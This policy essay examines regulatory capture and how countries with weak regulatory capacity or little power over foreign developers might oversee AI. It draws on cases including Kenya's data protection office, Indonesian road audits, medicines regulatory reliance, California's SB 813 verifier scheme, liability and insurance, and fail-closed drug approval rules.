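Some scholars think suspicion of close ties between regulators and industry has gone too far. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, challenges a tradition going back to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose associates portrayed the US Food and Drug Administration as controlled by industry and criticised it for presuming that most manufacturers could be trusted. The case for closeness is that regulators have to learn how a product works from the people who make it, and those people will explain more to someone they trust. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former officials who specialised in cybercrime. The staffer said these former officials helped Congress but also made points that served the exchange.

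Suppose, using invented figures, that an inspector who works closely with a company recognises 80 percent of serious problems but acts on only half of those, out of loyalty or fear. That inspector deals with 40 percent of the problems. A distant inspector who recognises 30 percent and acts on 95 percent of those deals with about 29 percent, so in this example the close inspector protects the public better despite being compromised. If the close inspector had to report every problem they recognised to someone independent, who acted on 95 percent of them, the share dealt with would rise to 76 percent.

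That is roughly what was missing at Boeing, where the representative who understood the danger could keep that information inside the company. This suggests separating the people who look for problems from those who decide what to do about them, and making it hard for the first group to stay silent. The 2020 law does part of this by requiring the disclosure of safety-critical information. American aviation had already separated the two roles in another way by having NASA collect pilots' reports while the FAA kept the power to punish.

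The best evidence that such changes can work comes from Gujarat, where reforms led private pollution auditors to report far more honestly while the state kept their expertise. If there are too few specialists to assign at random, a regulator could start by randomly checking the work of the inspectors who are closest to those they inspect.

Other remedies have weaker support. Wei and colleagues suggest limits on the jobs officials may take after leaving government, stronger reviews of conflicts of interest, public funding for independent research, and more technical staff inside government. They warn that strict limits on moving between industry and government could also keep out people whose knowledge the government needs. Most of their interviewees doubted that publishing lobbyists' contacts would be enough to curb influence, though a public record does give investigators a starting point.

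A more drastic proposal is to avoid creating a powerful regulator at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as an argument against a central government regulator for AI. It adds that AI companies would not be the only source of pressure, since teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals might try to use such a regulator to protect their work. The warning is fair, but private overseers can be captured too, as the old audit scheme in Gujarat showed.

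Companies can also use the accusation of capture to oppose regulation. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how an industry that wants no rules can claim that any regulator would end up serving big business. Carpenter and Moss argue that if firms have captured an agency to weaken its rules, abolishing the agency would give them more of what they wanted.

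## What happens in countries that lack regulatory capacity or power over developers?

Companies have little need to capture a regulator that can't enforce its rules or whose rules don't apply to them. Some states lack the capacity to enforce their own laws because their agencies have too few inspectors, too little money or no experience of bringing cases. Other states have a capable civil service but lack power over AI developers, because they can't license or tax a company based abroad or inspect its offices. Switzerland could staff an AI regulator but has no developer of the most advanced models to regulate. Kenya is short of both capacity and power over developers.

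Hiring more inspectors adds regulatory capacity, but a country's power over developers depends mostly on its bargaining power, and so on the size of its market. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue, with 20 percent coming from one large market and 0.1 percent from a small one. Leaving the large market would cost it $2 billion a year, while leaving the small one would cost only $10 million. If following a rule costs $15 million a year in either market, the developer will comply in the large one but can credibly threaten to leave the small one, however good the small country's regulator is.

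### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in twenty jurisdictions that must govern models built elsewhere. The sample includes rich countries such as France, Japan and the UK, poorer ones such as Kenya and Nigeria, and the EU as a whole. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched statute books, official gazettes and the websites of ministries and regulators for rules on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each provision's legal force and whom it bound, and noted when a complete search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

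The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions (22 percent) were in binding law, and 44 of those came from the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions had no domestic duty to report serious incidents, although EU law imposes one in France and Germany.

The documents named 144 governing bodies, of which nine were dedicated AI regulators. Almost half of the bodies had enforcement powers, but most of the 144 were ministries and regulators that existed before they were given responsibility for AI. Eleven jurisdictions had a body for evaluating models, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings. An evaluator in Canada or Japan could discover a dangerous capability and have no power to make the developer address it.

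Rules on evaluation were common but weak. Six of the 136 provisions were in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, applied to the company that built the model. (According to the paper's abstract, only the EU has such a duty.) Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 percent did not specify who would detect a breach. Only 14 percent of the rest, or about eight prohibitions, assigned monitoring to anyone other than the regulated party.

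These counts are based on the text of the rules. Schwab and colleagues did not observe whether companies obeyed the rules, or whether the bodies had the staff and money to use their powers. The sample isn't random, and it leaves out military and national security rules. The categories draw partly on EU law, which makes the EU look more complete. The mapping is therefore better evidence that a legal power is missing than that an existing one works.

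Some governments hope the EU's rules will protect their citizens too. An expert who reviewed the Swiss results said Switzerland lacks AI rules because it relies on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. This could work for safety measures built into a model, because maintaining a different model for each market is expensive. It is less likely to work for paperwork, since a company can give European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum. Canada has a voluntary code, but a Canadian expert told the researchers that it has little influence because major frontier developers have not signed it.

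### Copied institutions and overloaded agencies

Passing a law may do little for a state that lacks capacity, and a theory from development economics helps explain why. In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock identify "isomorphic mimicry" as one cause of the many reforms in poor countries that leave behind laws and agencies that don't do their job. A government under pressure to show progress copies the visible features of a successful foreign institution, such as its statute and organisation chart, which is quicker than changing how officials behave. Donors often reward this copying because they can easily confirm that a law has passed but not that anyone enforces it.

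Another cause of weak regulation is premature load-bearing, or giving a new agency more duties than it can perform. An inspectorate with ten employees has to ignore most of a law written for a thousand. Its staff and the companies it regulates then learn that the rules are optional, and the agency may end up weaker than if it had started with one manageable task. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting with a problem that local officials want to solve, trying small changes, and adding duties as the agency becomes able to handle them.

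AI bills in several countries would do the opposite. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found the most demanding draft duties for developers in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile. Kenya's bill would create an AI Commissioner with enforcement powers, and the Kenyan and Nigerian bills would each have a regulator accredit AI auditors. A regulator that accredits auditors must be able to tell good ones from bad ones, and the field has few specialists anywhere. The theory predicts trouble, but none of the four bills had passed when the mapping closed, so none had tested that prediction.

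After an agency fails, it is easy to say that it only copied the form of a working regulator. But in its first few years, an agency that is slowly learning its job can look much like a façade. Better signs of a real agency are that it has made decisions that cost somebody money and that it does more now than when it opened.

### Kenya's data protection office

Kenya set up its Office of the Data Protection Commissioner in November 2020 to enforce a 2019 privacy law that covers companies in every sector. According to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, the office had 10 employees in its first year against an approved staff of 92, and it received 11 million shillings (then about $100,000) after asking the Treasury for 50 million. Immaculate Kassait, the first commissioner, later recalled that some institutions answered the office's letters by asking "Who are you?", according to the Nairobi news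 outlet Capital FM (2026).

Kenya's data protection office was badly overloaded at first, but judging by its later record, it doesn't seem to exist only on paper. By January 2026 it had received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, according to allAfrica's *ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants* (2026). New York's consumer agency apparently received two complaints in two years about hiring software. Kenya's law covers all personal data, not just one type of software, so its office would be expected to receive more complaints. Still, thousands of Kenyans knew that the office existed and thought it worth contacting.

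Under its previous plan, the office registered more than 11,000 organisations, carried out over 100 audits and resolved 98.5 percent of complaints, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya strengthens data governance with new ODPC strategic plan*. The resolution rate is hard to interpret because a resolved complaint may be one that the office dismissed, and only 2 percent of complaints led to compensation orders. At roughly 25 audits a year, the office would need more than 400 years to audit every registered organisation once. This matters less if it picks the right organisations to audit, as the inspectors in Gujarat did with the dirtiest factories.

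The office is still short of money. A study by KIPPRA, a public policy institute, found that its budget fell well below those in other countries, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2024). The office's plan for 2025 to 2029 would cost 12.6 billion shillings, just under $100 million, and 29 percent of that had no funding. Kassait said the office would look to industry partners to help cover the deficit, according to Kenya News Agency (2025). This could let industry capture an already under-resourced regulator. A firm that pays for a particular project can threaten to stop paying, whereas a legally required fee on every registered company gives no single company much influence.

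Even with a full regulatory budget, Kenya would still lack power over foreign developers. In November 2026, Kassait warned that dependence on foreign technology and limited local expertise weakened the country's bargaining position with multinational companies (Capital FM, *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure*, 2026). Parliament has since approved Lydia Chelagat Sitienei as her successor (Capital FM, 2026). If Kenya's AI bill passes, the new AI Commissioner may have to compete with Sitienei's office for the same few specialists.

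### More policies, few overseers

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 135 countries, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. It recorded whether each country had a law, policy or strategy on topics such as transparency, children's rights and public procurement, and whether the government had done anything to carry it out. It found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases worldwide and 45 percent in developing economies.

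Even the 55 percent figure overstates how much oversight there is, because the index counts training courses and workshops as implementation. Seventy countries had held these, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. A ministry that publishes an AI policy and holds a workshop about it can count as having implemented the policy without anyone having examined an AI system.

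The trend fits the theory of copied institutions fairly well. Between the index's 2024 and 2026 editions, the average number of topics covered by a developing country rose from 2.5 to 4.7. But 78 percent of the coverage in those countries was non-binding, compared with 42 percent in developed economies. The index recorded 76 gains in enforceable rules, of which nine were in developing countries and 51 came from the EU's AI Act.

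Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that funds AI projects, disputes part of this explanation in the index's foreword. He argues that developing countries choose non-binding rules because they lack bargaining power, not legal skill. They depend on technology they can't yet replace, so a strict rule may hurt them more than it hurts the supplier. He cites Peru as evidence of their legal skill. In September 2025 it adopted a binding decree that bans systems that manipulate people's decisions. The decree also requires human rights assessments before anyone uses high-risk AI in areas such as employment and education.

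Peru shows that a developing country can write a demanding law, but Adams and colleagues' profile of the country describes what the decree requires, not how often anyone has enforced it. Schwab and colleagues credit Peru with nothing but prohibitions because they counted only rules directed at general-purpose AI. Peru can therefore look like a leader in one survey and seem to have almost no AI rules in another.

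### Public systems that nobody has examined

Governments have put many AI systems into use without any outside check. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, searched for published audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty from the past decade. Researchers had documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, often without being able to tell whether they were still in use. The search found no fully published independent audits in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, a British government study in 2024 counted 524 firms that sold AI assurance in the UK.

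Galdon Clavell and Magaard work with Eticas, the organisation that audited VioGén in Spain, and their paper describes an audit that never became public. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a system that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country. The paper does not name the country because of a confidentiality agreement. Each month the system produced lists of children for local welfare offices to look at first. Officials described the score as a child's risk of harm, but it predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family. The developers had tested five possible targets and chosen the one the model could predict best.

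The system's advertised accuracy was also misleading. Its developers reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which means that, given one child who had been separated and one who had not, the model would score the separated child higher 94 percent of the time. But only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and the system raised an alert for the top 5 percent of scores. Among 100,000 children, it would therefore flag 5,000, including 219 (73 percent) of the roughly 300 who would be separated, and miss the other 81. Welfare staff would have to check about 23 flagged children for each one who was later separated. Some of the others might also need help, but an office with few caseworkers could not visit every flagged child.

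The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information, although its developers had left both groups out of the training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone adopted the recommendations, and they assume the system is still running.

An academic centre on another continent had helped to develop that system, which illustrates how developers can be beyond a country's reach. When one country holds the documentation, another hosts the training and the children live in a third, each party can say that someone else is responsible. Outsiders may be unable to examine a system at all. Amnesty International tried to audit Telangana's welfare system but could not get access.

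Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage of audits is "not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem". They say auditors will appear once someone requires audits and pays for them. They point to thirteen inexpensive assessments by Eticas in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, each of which found something the developers could fix. They want development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants and to secure the right to publish the results before the work begins. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 but assigns only at most $21 million, less than half of one percent, to oversight and governance.

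Eticas sells audits, so it would benefit from such a requirement. The paper also partly contradicts itself, because it later calls state capacity "the binding constraint". A funder can pay for an audit of a landslide warning system in Rwanda, but the warning is useless if nobody can get it from a dashboard to a village. A funder's requirement would help most where the fault is in the software and its developers can fix it. Someone would also need to oversee the funder, because the report on the child welfare system went unpublished even though a funder had prompted the audit.

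### Audits on Indonesian roads

A road-building programme in Indonesia provides strong evidence that oversight can work in a weak state. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 villages that had each received money for a small road. The central government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. Olken chose some villages at random and had officials tell them, before construction began, that the agency was certain to audit them and would read out its findings at an open village meeting.

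Olken measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with what independent engineers estimated it had cost. The engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained, and surveyed local prices and wages. They also built short test roads to learn how much material is lost in construction without theft.

When village officials knew they would be audited, missing spending fell by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28 percent to 19 percent. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average. The auditors worked for a government with a serious corruption problem, but the threat of an audit still changed what village officials did, without the whole state having to be reformed first.

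In Olken's study of Indonesian road projects, almost a fifth of the money still went missing despite audits, and the audits led officials to hire more of their own relatives, which is harder for auditors to challenge. Roads are also unusually easy to audit, because they stay in place and an engineer can dig them up without the builder's permission. An Indonesian auditor examining a foreign chatbot would need the developer's cooperation to see anything beyond its answers. Olken's result therefore gives more hope for systems a government runs on its own computers, such as a welfare algorithm, than for models it rents from abroad.

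### Compliance without an AI law

Governments can also use powers they already have. Schwab and colleagues give several examples of existing bodies that have changed how organisations use AI, none of which needed a general AI law.

| Body | Source of influence | What it asks for or has obtained | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates | Licences of financial firms | Yearly outside security reviews of the firms' AI suppliers | Everyone without a financial licence |
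| Japanese government buyers | Public contracts | Checks before release and again after a major model update | Developers that don't sell to the government |
| Chile's consumer agency | A recommendation to businesses | Chatbots on commercial sites that identify themselves as AI | Most risks other than deception about what the customer is talking to |
| Brazil's National Council of Justice | Authority over the courts | Reports within 72 hours of harmful events involving generative AI | AI systems outside the courts |

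The Emirati document is formally guidance, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. A Japanese expert said companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, industry resisted the consumer agency's recommendation at first but later followed it. The accounts from Japan and Chile come from interviews, and the researchers did not measure compliance.

Regulating local buyers can partly make up for a country's lack of power over foreign developers. A central bank can't inspect a developer in California, but it can tell local banks not to buy from a supplier that refuses a security review. The supplier then has to decide whether keeping those customers is worth undergoing the review. If regulators in several large economies asked for the same evidence, more suppliers would probably agree to provide it.

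AI rules enforced through existing regulators do less for a state that lacks capacity, because they depend on a regulator that already works. The financial guidance with real force came from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, the UK and Israel, where banks already answer to an established supervisor. A country whose banking regulator is already overloaded would gain little by making it responsible for AI as well.

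Existing sector rules, when applied to AI, also still cover only the problems they were written for. A banking rule may require a report after a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious payment, but a model could give thousands of customers bad financial advice without causing any of these. Of the 97 sector-specific provisions in the mapping, only four called for evaluating the model itself, and none was enforceable.

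### What capacity scores leave out

The Japanese and Chilean cases support a wider objection to judging countries' regulatory capacity by their documents. Someone who surveyed only statutes would find no binding law on general-purpose AI in either country and would miss the officials who get results without one. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this emerged from interviews rather than from their method. Their mapping also omits bodies that are active in practice but not named in any AI document. South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, has no entry in any of the four areas, even though it has a data protection law and a regulator to enforce it.

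Cybersecurity scores can also make a country look safer than it is. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) criticises a widely used model for rating national cybersecurity, which assessors have applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Both researchers have worked on such assessments. Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, then rate the country's laws and institutions. A country can earn credit for a public awareness campaign without anyone checking how many people it reached.

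Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy. But in interview studies there, people who lived in or visited homes with smart devices often didn't know that the devices were recording them, and had no practical way to complain. Domestic workers and children had little say in how other people set up cameras. The interviews covered only smart home devices and can't show how common these problems are. A study in Kenya with 500 survey participants and 20 interviews also found that data protection rules were not enforced in practice and that the public had a poor understanding of the risks. The 9,061 complaints to Kenya's commissioner are consistent with this, since they amount to fewer than 2,000 a year in a country of more than 50 million people.

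AI readiness indices also disagree with each other. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven that found average correlations of only 33 to 47 percent. This matters because donors use such scores to decide where to send money. If a new strategy raises a country's score and a year of casework does not, officials have a reason to write the strategy. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock think copied institutions come about this way.

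Adams and colleagues try to avoid this by scoring implementation as well as policies, and by deducting points when a government uses AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass biometric surveillance. They found credible evidence of such use in 35 countries. Because they rely on public evidence, a secretive government may lose fewer points than an open one. They also concede that a country with serious violations can still score fairly well.

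Assessors could learn more by testing a few institutions directly. They could file a complaint about an automated decision, as the New York State Comptroller's staff did by telephone, and record whether anyone answered, how long it took and whether anything changed. This would cost little, and publishing another strategy would not improve a government's result.

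## Which safeguards need less from an overseer?

A government that can't soon build a capable AI regulator could choose safeguards that need less from one. Machine-checked proofs are an example, but they work only for claims that someone can state precisely. Paying private auditors centrally and back-checking their work makes them easier to trust, though a regulator still has to run the scheme. Other safeguards apply more widely and relax some of the five requirements by passing work to a foreign agency, a private firm, a court or the public, so they depend on the recipient being able to do it.

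### Relying on another country's regulator

Medicines regulators often cope with a shortage of experts by using each other's work. In regulatory reliance, a regulator gives "significant weight" to another agency's assessment but stays responsible for its own decision, according to the World Health Organization definition quoted by Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance*. Rich countries, including the UK, Switzerland and Australia, also use reliance, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*. That paper distinguishes reliance from recognition, in which a regulator accepts the foreign decision itself.

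South Africa's medicines regulator inherited a backlog of about 16,000 applications when it opened in February 2018. Its predecessor had reviewed every application in full, and from 2011 to 2017 it took a median of almost six years to register a new product. The new regulator offered a shorter review to applicants who supplied the complete assessment report from a trusted foreign agency, usually the European Medicines Agency. Danks and colleagues found that new medicines took 446 days to authorise with the shorter review and 619 with a full one. The regulator had cleared the backlog by December 2022.

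The regulator also dealt with its staff shortage and improved its information systems, so reliance doesn't explain all of the faster approvals. Medicines that came with a European report may also have been better documented. Some of the researchers worked for the regulator, and the study measured how fast medicines were approved rather than how safe they were.

Sharing documents with regulators doesn't guarantee a fast decision. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* describes a pilot in which 19 countries received the same documents on a new use for a cancer medicine. By May 2025, 15 had approved it. Thailand took three months instead of its usual 12, but Nigeria took seven months, compared with a standard of three.

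A regulator that relies on a foreign agency's assessment must still confirm that the product is essentially the same one the agency assessed. It must also check local conditions, such as whether a medicine stays stable in a hot climate. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) adds tasks that no foreign agency can take over, including watching for side effects, checking products on the market, and overseeing local manufacturers and distributors. Countries often neglect these tasks. WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) reported that 46 of its member states could assess the quality of medical products, but only 25 regularly checked all kinds of medical products on the market.

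WHO grades national regulatory agencies from 1 to 4 to help other regulators decide which ones to trust. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system, and the number of African regulators at that level rose from two in 2018 to seven in 2025. WHO also keeps a list of authorities that meet the highest international standards, which covered 39 agencies in August 2025 (WHO, 2025). WHO has a separate list of trusted regulators for medical devices, but the agencies that rely on it are responsible for their decision to use it (WHO, 2026).

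The African Medicines Agency, which began work in Kigali in October 2025, pools African expertise to review vaccines and other complex products, starting with experts from the continent's level 3 regulators. In *Africa’s New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* (Adepoju, 2026), its head, Delese Mimi Darko, says the agency "is only as strong as its agencies", because national regulators must still make sure that the product people receive is the one it reviewed. By July 2026, 33 of the African Union's 55 states had ratified the agency's treaty, but South Africa, which has one of the stronger regulators, had not.

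Regulators who rely on another regulator's judgment also inherit its mistakes. If ten regulators examined a product independently and each had a 50 percent chance of noticing a defect, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about one in a thousand. If nine of them relied on the tenth, that chance would be one in two. Before the 737 MAX crashes, aviation regulators around the world had largely relied on the FAA's certification. But they had kept the power to decide for themselves, and several grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

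### What AI institutes can share

AI institutes have begun to share tests. The British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, and in 2025 a larger group, which included Kenya, tried out common tests for AI agents in several languages. These exercises improve the institutes' methods and let small institutes learn from large ones. But they don't produce an approval that another state could adopt, since neither the British nor the American institute approves models.

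Two features of the South African scheme would be hard to reproduce for AI. Its reviewers worked from unredacted foreign reports, whereas Anthropic removed much of the important evidence from METR's October assessment before publication. Confirming that two products are the same is also harder for AI. A chemist can test whether two tablets contain the same ingredient, but a state that uses another party's test results for a model depends on the developer to confirm that local users get the tested version with the same safeguards.

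A state that relies on another government's oversight would also have to test the model in local languages, find out about incidents within its borders and make the developer respond to them. The EU's AI Office is the most plausible agency to rely on because it can demand documents and order changes. Other states would need the office or the developer to share its findings, and a state with a small market has little power to make either do so.

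### Licensing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments oversee a few private regulators instead of every AI company. A government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show their methods met it. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch to another. The government would measure the results and suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that fell short.

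Under this arrangement, the state needs less competence and time. An agency might watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and those regulators could pay salaries that governments can't. Because all licensed regulators must meet the same standard, Hadfield and Clark expect them to compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how much harm they tolerate.

That works only if the government can measure the result. It can count car accidents, but catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure. If one private regulator's clients had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's had a 5 percent chance, there would be about a three in four chance that the government saw no catastrophe from either group in five years. For the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark therefore want a group of experts to judge the private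 regulators' methods, so the government would still need scarce specialists.

It is also hard for a private regulator to stay independent when it has few clients. If five frontier developers divided their business among three private regulators, each regulator would have fewer than two clients on average, and losing one would cost it more than half its income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail in a market this small, and that private regulators might help clients cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had legal protection from liability and no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a regulator would oversee.

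### California's voluntary version

California adopted a weaker form of this idea in SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Auditors can apply to become "independent verification organizations", and the state's Government Operations Agency decides which ones qualify. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing verifiers and the procedures for suspending or removing them, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). No AI company has to hire a verifier, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary and flexible. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

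SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Factories in Gujarat also paid their own auditors, and the hope of being hired again was enough to make auditors file false reports. SB 813 doesn't require the agency to assign verifiers or repeat any of their tests. Verifiers must report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to report their findings about AI systems. The agency could remove a dishonest verifier, but it has no routine way to identify one.

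The agency may also be short of money for this work. The law doesn't appropriate any, and legislators dropped a clause that would have let the state charge verifiers fees, as the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

The final law makes an important improvement on the first draft, because a court may consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to accept it as proof of care. The first draft told the attorney general to designate private certifiers, and would have given a company with a certified product a defence against most lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards, and noted doubts about whether the attorney general had the resources and technical skill to supervise them. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to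 become a certifier itself.

A bill in Ohio would give verified systems more protection than California does. The state's attorney general would license and remove verifiers, and courts would presume that a verified system's developer was not liable unless the claimant showed otherwise, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. Companies would have a stronger reason to join, but a bad verifier would do more harm because its victims would find it harder to sue.

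### Leaving it to courts and insurers

Under liability law, nobody has to approve an AI system in advance. If it injures someone, that person can sue for damages, which gives the developer a reason to be careful. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents and pay compensation, so the state needs no specialist agency with its own information and authority. Victims can also sue without a regulator's permission, so it doesn't matter whether the regulator is captured. In Australia, a woman who had received a Robodebt demand brought a test case that led the government to concede in November 2019 that her debt was not valid.

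The work passes to the victims, who must learn that an AI system harmed them, find a lawyer and prove who was at fault. Job applicants rejected by hiring software may never learn that it harmed them. If the developer is foreign, a claimant who wins at home may still have to collect the money abroad.

The 1984 Bhopal gas leak shows what can happen when courts are slow and the harm is enormous. A pesticide plant owned by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. American courts sent the victims' claims back to India. The Indian government sought more than $3 billion, but the company settled for $470 million in 1989, and many victims waited years longer for their share. An Indian court convicted seven former managers in 2010, more than 25 years after the leak.

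Liability also gives too little incentive when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Let Δp be the amount by which a precaution reduces the chance of a disaster, H the harm, A the company's assets and q the chance that the victims win. A company that cares only about money will pay for the precaution only if it costs less than

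Δp × q × min(H, A)

Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected benefit to society is $1 billion. A company with $50 billion in assets and a 50 percent chance of losing in court has an expected saving of only $25 million, so it will skip the precaution.

A law could require companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them. Inspection by insurers has worked for some dangerous machines. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, when explosions were common enough for it to learn their causes. But insurers have little experience of losses from frontier AI, and models change before insurers can gather much. Insurers can also refuse to cover an unfamiliar risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional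 exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, argue that insurers can't price AI risk until governments set clear liability standards. Freedman runs Fathom, so he has an interest in the licensed verifiers that the essay recommends. The point about insurers is still sound, because an insurer has to know what its client might owe before it can set a premium. Even a well-designed insurance market may not cover the largest losses. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide more than $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for damage beyond that.

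### Rules that fail closed

Some rules keep protecting people even when the overseer does nothing. Engineers say such a rule fails closed. A rule fails open if the overseer's inaction allows the activity to go ahead.

American drug law switched from allowing new drugs by default to blocking them by default after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer could start selling a new drug after a waiting period, normally 60 days, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the waiting period each time. A busier or less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. The company withdrew the application in March 1962, after reports from Europe had revealed the danger. Later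 that year Congress required the FDA to approve each new drug before sale, so a drug could no longer reach the market just because the FDA had failed to object in time.

Under a rule that fails closed, the overseer needs less time and less proof of harm. The company must supply the evidence, and it can't profit from delay. But when the agency is slow, people have to do without useful products. Some of the medicines in South Africa's backlog, for example, were presumably safe and would have helped patients. If AI regulators had to approve every model and were equally slow, companies might offer their products only in other countries, and users might turn to unapproved copies.

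The rule also needs something to block the activity until the overseer approves it. When a pharmacy refuses to stock an unapproved drug, the FDA doesn't have to act to prevent its sale there, but a ban on certain uses of AI doesn't stop anyone from downloading a model at home. Most of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found didn't specify who would detect a breach, so in practice the banned uses may continue unless someone intervenes. A government without an AI regulator may still control something a company needs, such as a bank's licence or a public contract.

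Numerical thresholds reduce the skill an official needs. According to Hadfield and Clark, China's technical standard for generative AI services requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. An official can check these percentages without understanding how the model works, but can't tell from them whether a developer trained the model to pass that particular kind of test. The effects on quality and cost are unknown.

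Thresholds based on computing power go out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that several of them would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from training after the initial stage. If a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the computing needed for a given ability falls to a quarter each year, then after three years a developer could match a model on the threshold with about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, and the law would not apply. The paper recommends regulating the leading companies instead of individual models, since a company is easier to identify and changes more slowly.

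Another option is to let every approval lapse after a fixed period. The first version of SB 813 would have ended a certifier's designation after three years unless the certifier successfully reapplied. The final law sets no expiry date, so unless the agency adds one, a verifier will keep its status until someone revokes it.

Expiry dates on approvals create regular work for the overseer. An agency with 120 approved systems and three-year approvals has to review 40 systems a year. If each review takes ten staff-weeks, the agency needs about nine full-time people to do them. An agency with two people will either let the approvals of good systems lapse or renew everything without reviewing it. Gujarat's auditors had to renew their certification every two years but still filed false reports.

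### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, compares two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy. They argue that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms, because on patrol it spends much of its time where nothing is wrong, while an alarm directs it to a likely violation and other people do most of the work of finding it.

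With fire alarms, an overseer needs less time and information, and many independent watchers are harder to capture than one agency. The best evidence concerns corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17 percent of them and the media 13 percent, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers are often legally entitled to a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent in other industries.

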